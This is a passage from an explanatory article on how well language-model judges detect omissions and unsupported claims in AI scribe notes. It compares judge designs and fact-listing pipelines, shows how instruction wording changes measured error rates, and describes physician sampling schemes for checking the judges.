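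A hospital also has no clean copy of each note to compare with. When the judge was given one note at a time, the best design flagged 8.3 percent of the notes with omissions and 6.5 percent of the clean ones. Two designs flagged over 40 percent of the notes with omissions, but also about 32 percent of the clean notes. Physicians don't seem to have the same weakness. When Biro's team tested physicians on drafted replies to patients, the physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors.

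An open question fails because language models work by relating pieces of text to one another, and an omission leaves the judge no text to examine. A judge can check the claim that the caller's abdomen is soft by looking for an examination in the transcript, but when it is asked whether anything is missing, none of the report's five plausible sentences points to penicillin. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier test outside medicine, AbsenceBench, in which models found deletions much more easily when a placeholder marked each one. A reviewer of a real report can't add placeholders without already knowing what is missing.

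The team tried to improve the open question by deleting the instruction telling its company's judge that omissions were not errors, but this did not help. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised detection from 13.1 to 25.6 percent without more false alarms, but the judge still flagged 12.1 percent of clean notes. A Gemini model showed the same gap between added and missing content in two of the designs. It did better on single notes, so a stronger judge may catch more omissions without any other change.

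### Listing the facts first

A language model can look for omissions by listing the facts in the transcript and checking whether the note includes each one. "Does the note say that she is allergic to penicillin?" is much easier to answer than "Is anything missing?" OmitEHR and CARE also start from individual sentences in the source. Fox's team tested two methods.

- **A pipeline of separate steps.** One model call lists the facts without seeing the note. Another removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the rest for severity. The judge then decides whether each fact is in the note, and the software flags the note if any critical fact is absent.
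- **A single prompt.** The judge lists the facts and checks them in one call, with room to reason, and returns a score. Any score below 10 is a flag. An automatic prompt-writing program had produced this prompt, which worked poorly until the team let the judge reason before answering.

The table compares them with three of the eight simpler designs. The first two columns of figures show how often the flawed note scored below its clean counterpart, with ties counted as half.

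| Judge | Added or altered content | Omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only, yes or no, asked once | 87.5% | 50.0% | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support and completeness, yes or no, asked once | 79.2% | 53.9% | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness, scored, asked eight times | 93.9% | 63.4% | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Pipeline | 66.1% | 79.5% | 24.6% | 2.7% |
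| Single prompt | 97.8% | 67.0% | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Both methods still miss most omissions. They do better on critical ones, of which the pipeline detects 39.7 percent and the single prompt 58.9 percent. The pipeline costs about 45 cents per note and identifies the missing fact, so a physician can check the flag in seconds. The single prompt costs about 5 cents per call, and its figures come from a majority vote of three runs. It returns only a score, so the physician has to search for the omission. The pipeline is poor at detecting added content, because an invented sentence doesn't remove any listed fact, so it needs a second judge to check for unsupported claims.

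The list alone brings only part of the improvement. An ordinary judge that had the list but still gave one overall score ranked 63.4 percent of omission pairs correctly, up from 57.0 percent. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised this to 78.6 percent. Averaging the verdicts loses much of that gain, since one missing fact among 38 hardly changes the average. On the same notes and at the same false alarm rate, the average detected 7.6 percent of omissions and the rule about critical facts detected 20.6 percent.

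Both methods rarely flag an omission when the fact missing from one part of the note still appears in another. Of 57 such notes, the pipeline flagged none and the single prompt flagged four. The remaining mention was nearly always under a different heading.

A physician on the team reviewed 10 notes on which the pipeline and the best simple judge disagreed, without knowing which judgment came from which, and sided with the pipeline every time. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because he had helped design the test. He was less convinced by the pipeline's severity grades. Of ten facts the pipeline graded critical, he rated one critical at first and six after considering the context. No independent physician has marked omissions in these notes.

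The detection rates also changed on real output from commercial scribes. The team ran both methods on 87 notes with a confirmed omission and 174 with no confirmed error of any kind. The pipeline flagged 51.7 percent of the notes with an omission and 22.4 percent of the others, while the single prompt flagged 85.1 and 44.2 percent. Some of the apparent false alarms were probably real omissions that the earlier check had excluded as too minor. With a stricter cutoff, the single prompt flagged 32.2 and 5.2 percent. A hospital would have to use its own notes to set the cutoff.

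### One instruction, eight times as many errors

Those 261 notes came from *One note in three*, a census of three commercial scribes in which models also did nearly all the marking. Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 search each of 565 notes 12 times, mostly for one type of error at a time. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to check. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then each tried to refute all 5,898, and a third model settled their disagreements. This left 618 errors, from which Fox and colleagues concluded that 31.3 percent of notes contained an error. The model calls for searching and checking cost about $530.

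The two checking models agreed on 86.2 percent of the candidates, but their kappa was 0.44 because both rejected most of them. To see how much the result depended on the instructions, the team rechecked 1,295 candidates from 115 notes. The strict instruction told the models to reject a candidate if they could reasonably defend the note. The lenient one told Claude Opus 5 to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, even if minor.

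| Who checked the 1,295 candidates | Candidates confirmed | Notes with a confirmed error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model settling splits | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The same notes can therefore have an error rate of 28 or 97 percent, depending on a few sentences of instruction. Changing the model under the strict instruction also doubled the share of notes with an error. An error rate from a model judge is of very little use to a buyer unless the vendor also publishes the judge's instructions.

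Two clinicians, the team's physician and an independent one, checked samples of the results. They upheld 32 of 33 confirmed errors. They also judged all 13 sampled candidates that the models had rated important and then rejected to be real errors. The clinicians may have applied a more lenient standard than the models, or they may have tended to accept whatever they were shown, since they accepted 45 of the 46 items. Including some invented errors in the samples would have distinguished between these explanations.

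### Which marks still need a physician

A model judge with the source record can now do much of the first search for unsupported claims. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2 percent of the statements in hospital summaries. But ranking a flawed note below a matching note without the flaw is easier than catching an error in a single note. On 300 physician-labeled texts with no source record, the best of eight simple judge designs detected 51.3 percent of wrong statements at a 10 percent false alarm rate. A judge can also find some missing facts if it lists them first, and it can draft severity grades using a written rubric.

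Models are much less reliable at deciding what matters. Somebody has to choose a standard for whether a fact belongs in a note, whether an inference is fair and how much harm an error could do, and small changes in the wording of that standard change the results. A model also can't discover anything that the record leaves out.

The caller's CT scan is also hard to mark, because neither checking for support nor listing the facts would show that she doesn't need it. A judge could check the scan against a guideline, but the cancer study suggests that the judge would mark advice leniently. NOHARM avoids the problem by using physicians' ratings, but these cover only a fixed set of cases, not new patients.

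Physicians need to sample the reports that a judge passes as well as those it flags. If 150 of 1,000 notes contain an omission and the pipeline performs as it did on the test pairs, it would flag about 37 of the 150 and 23 of the other 850. Physicians who read only the 60 flagged notes would find about a quarter of the notes with omissions. If they also read 100 of the 940 unflagged notes, they would expect to find about 12 more with an omission, which implies about 113 among all the unflagged notes and 150 in total.

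This takes 160 readings instead of 1,000, but the estimate is rough. Finding 12 in 100 would be compatible with a total of about 100 to 220, and reading 400 unflagged notes would roughly halve that range. The physicians need the transcript and time to check it, because they overlook omissions too, and any they miss would make the total too low. They should read flagged and unflagged notes in random order without knowing which were flagged, with a few planted errors and a few false ones. Whoever runs the judge has to repeat the exercise when the scribe, the note template, or the judge's model or instructions change, since any of these can alter both detection and false alarms.
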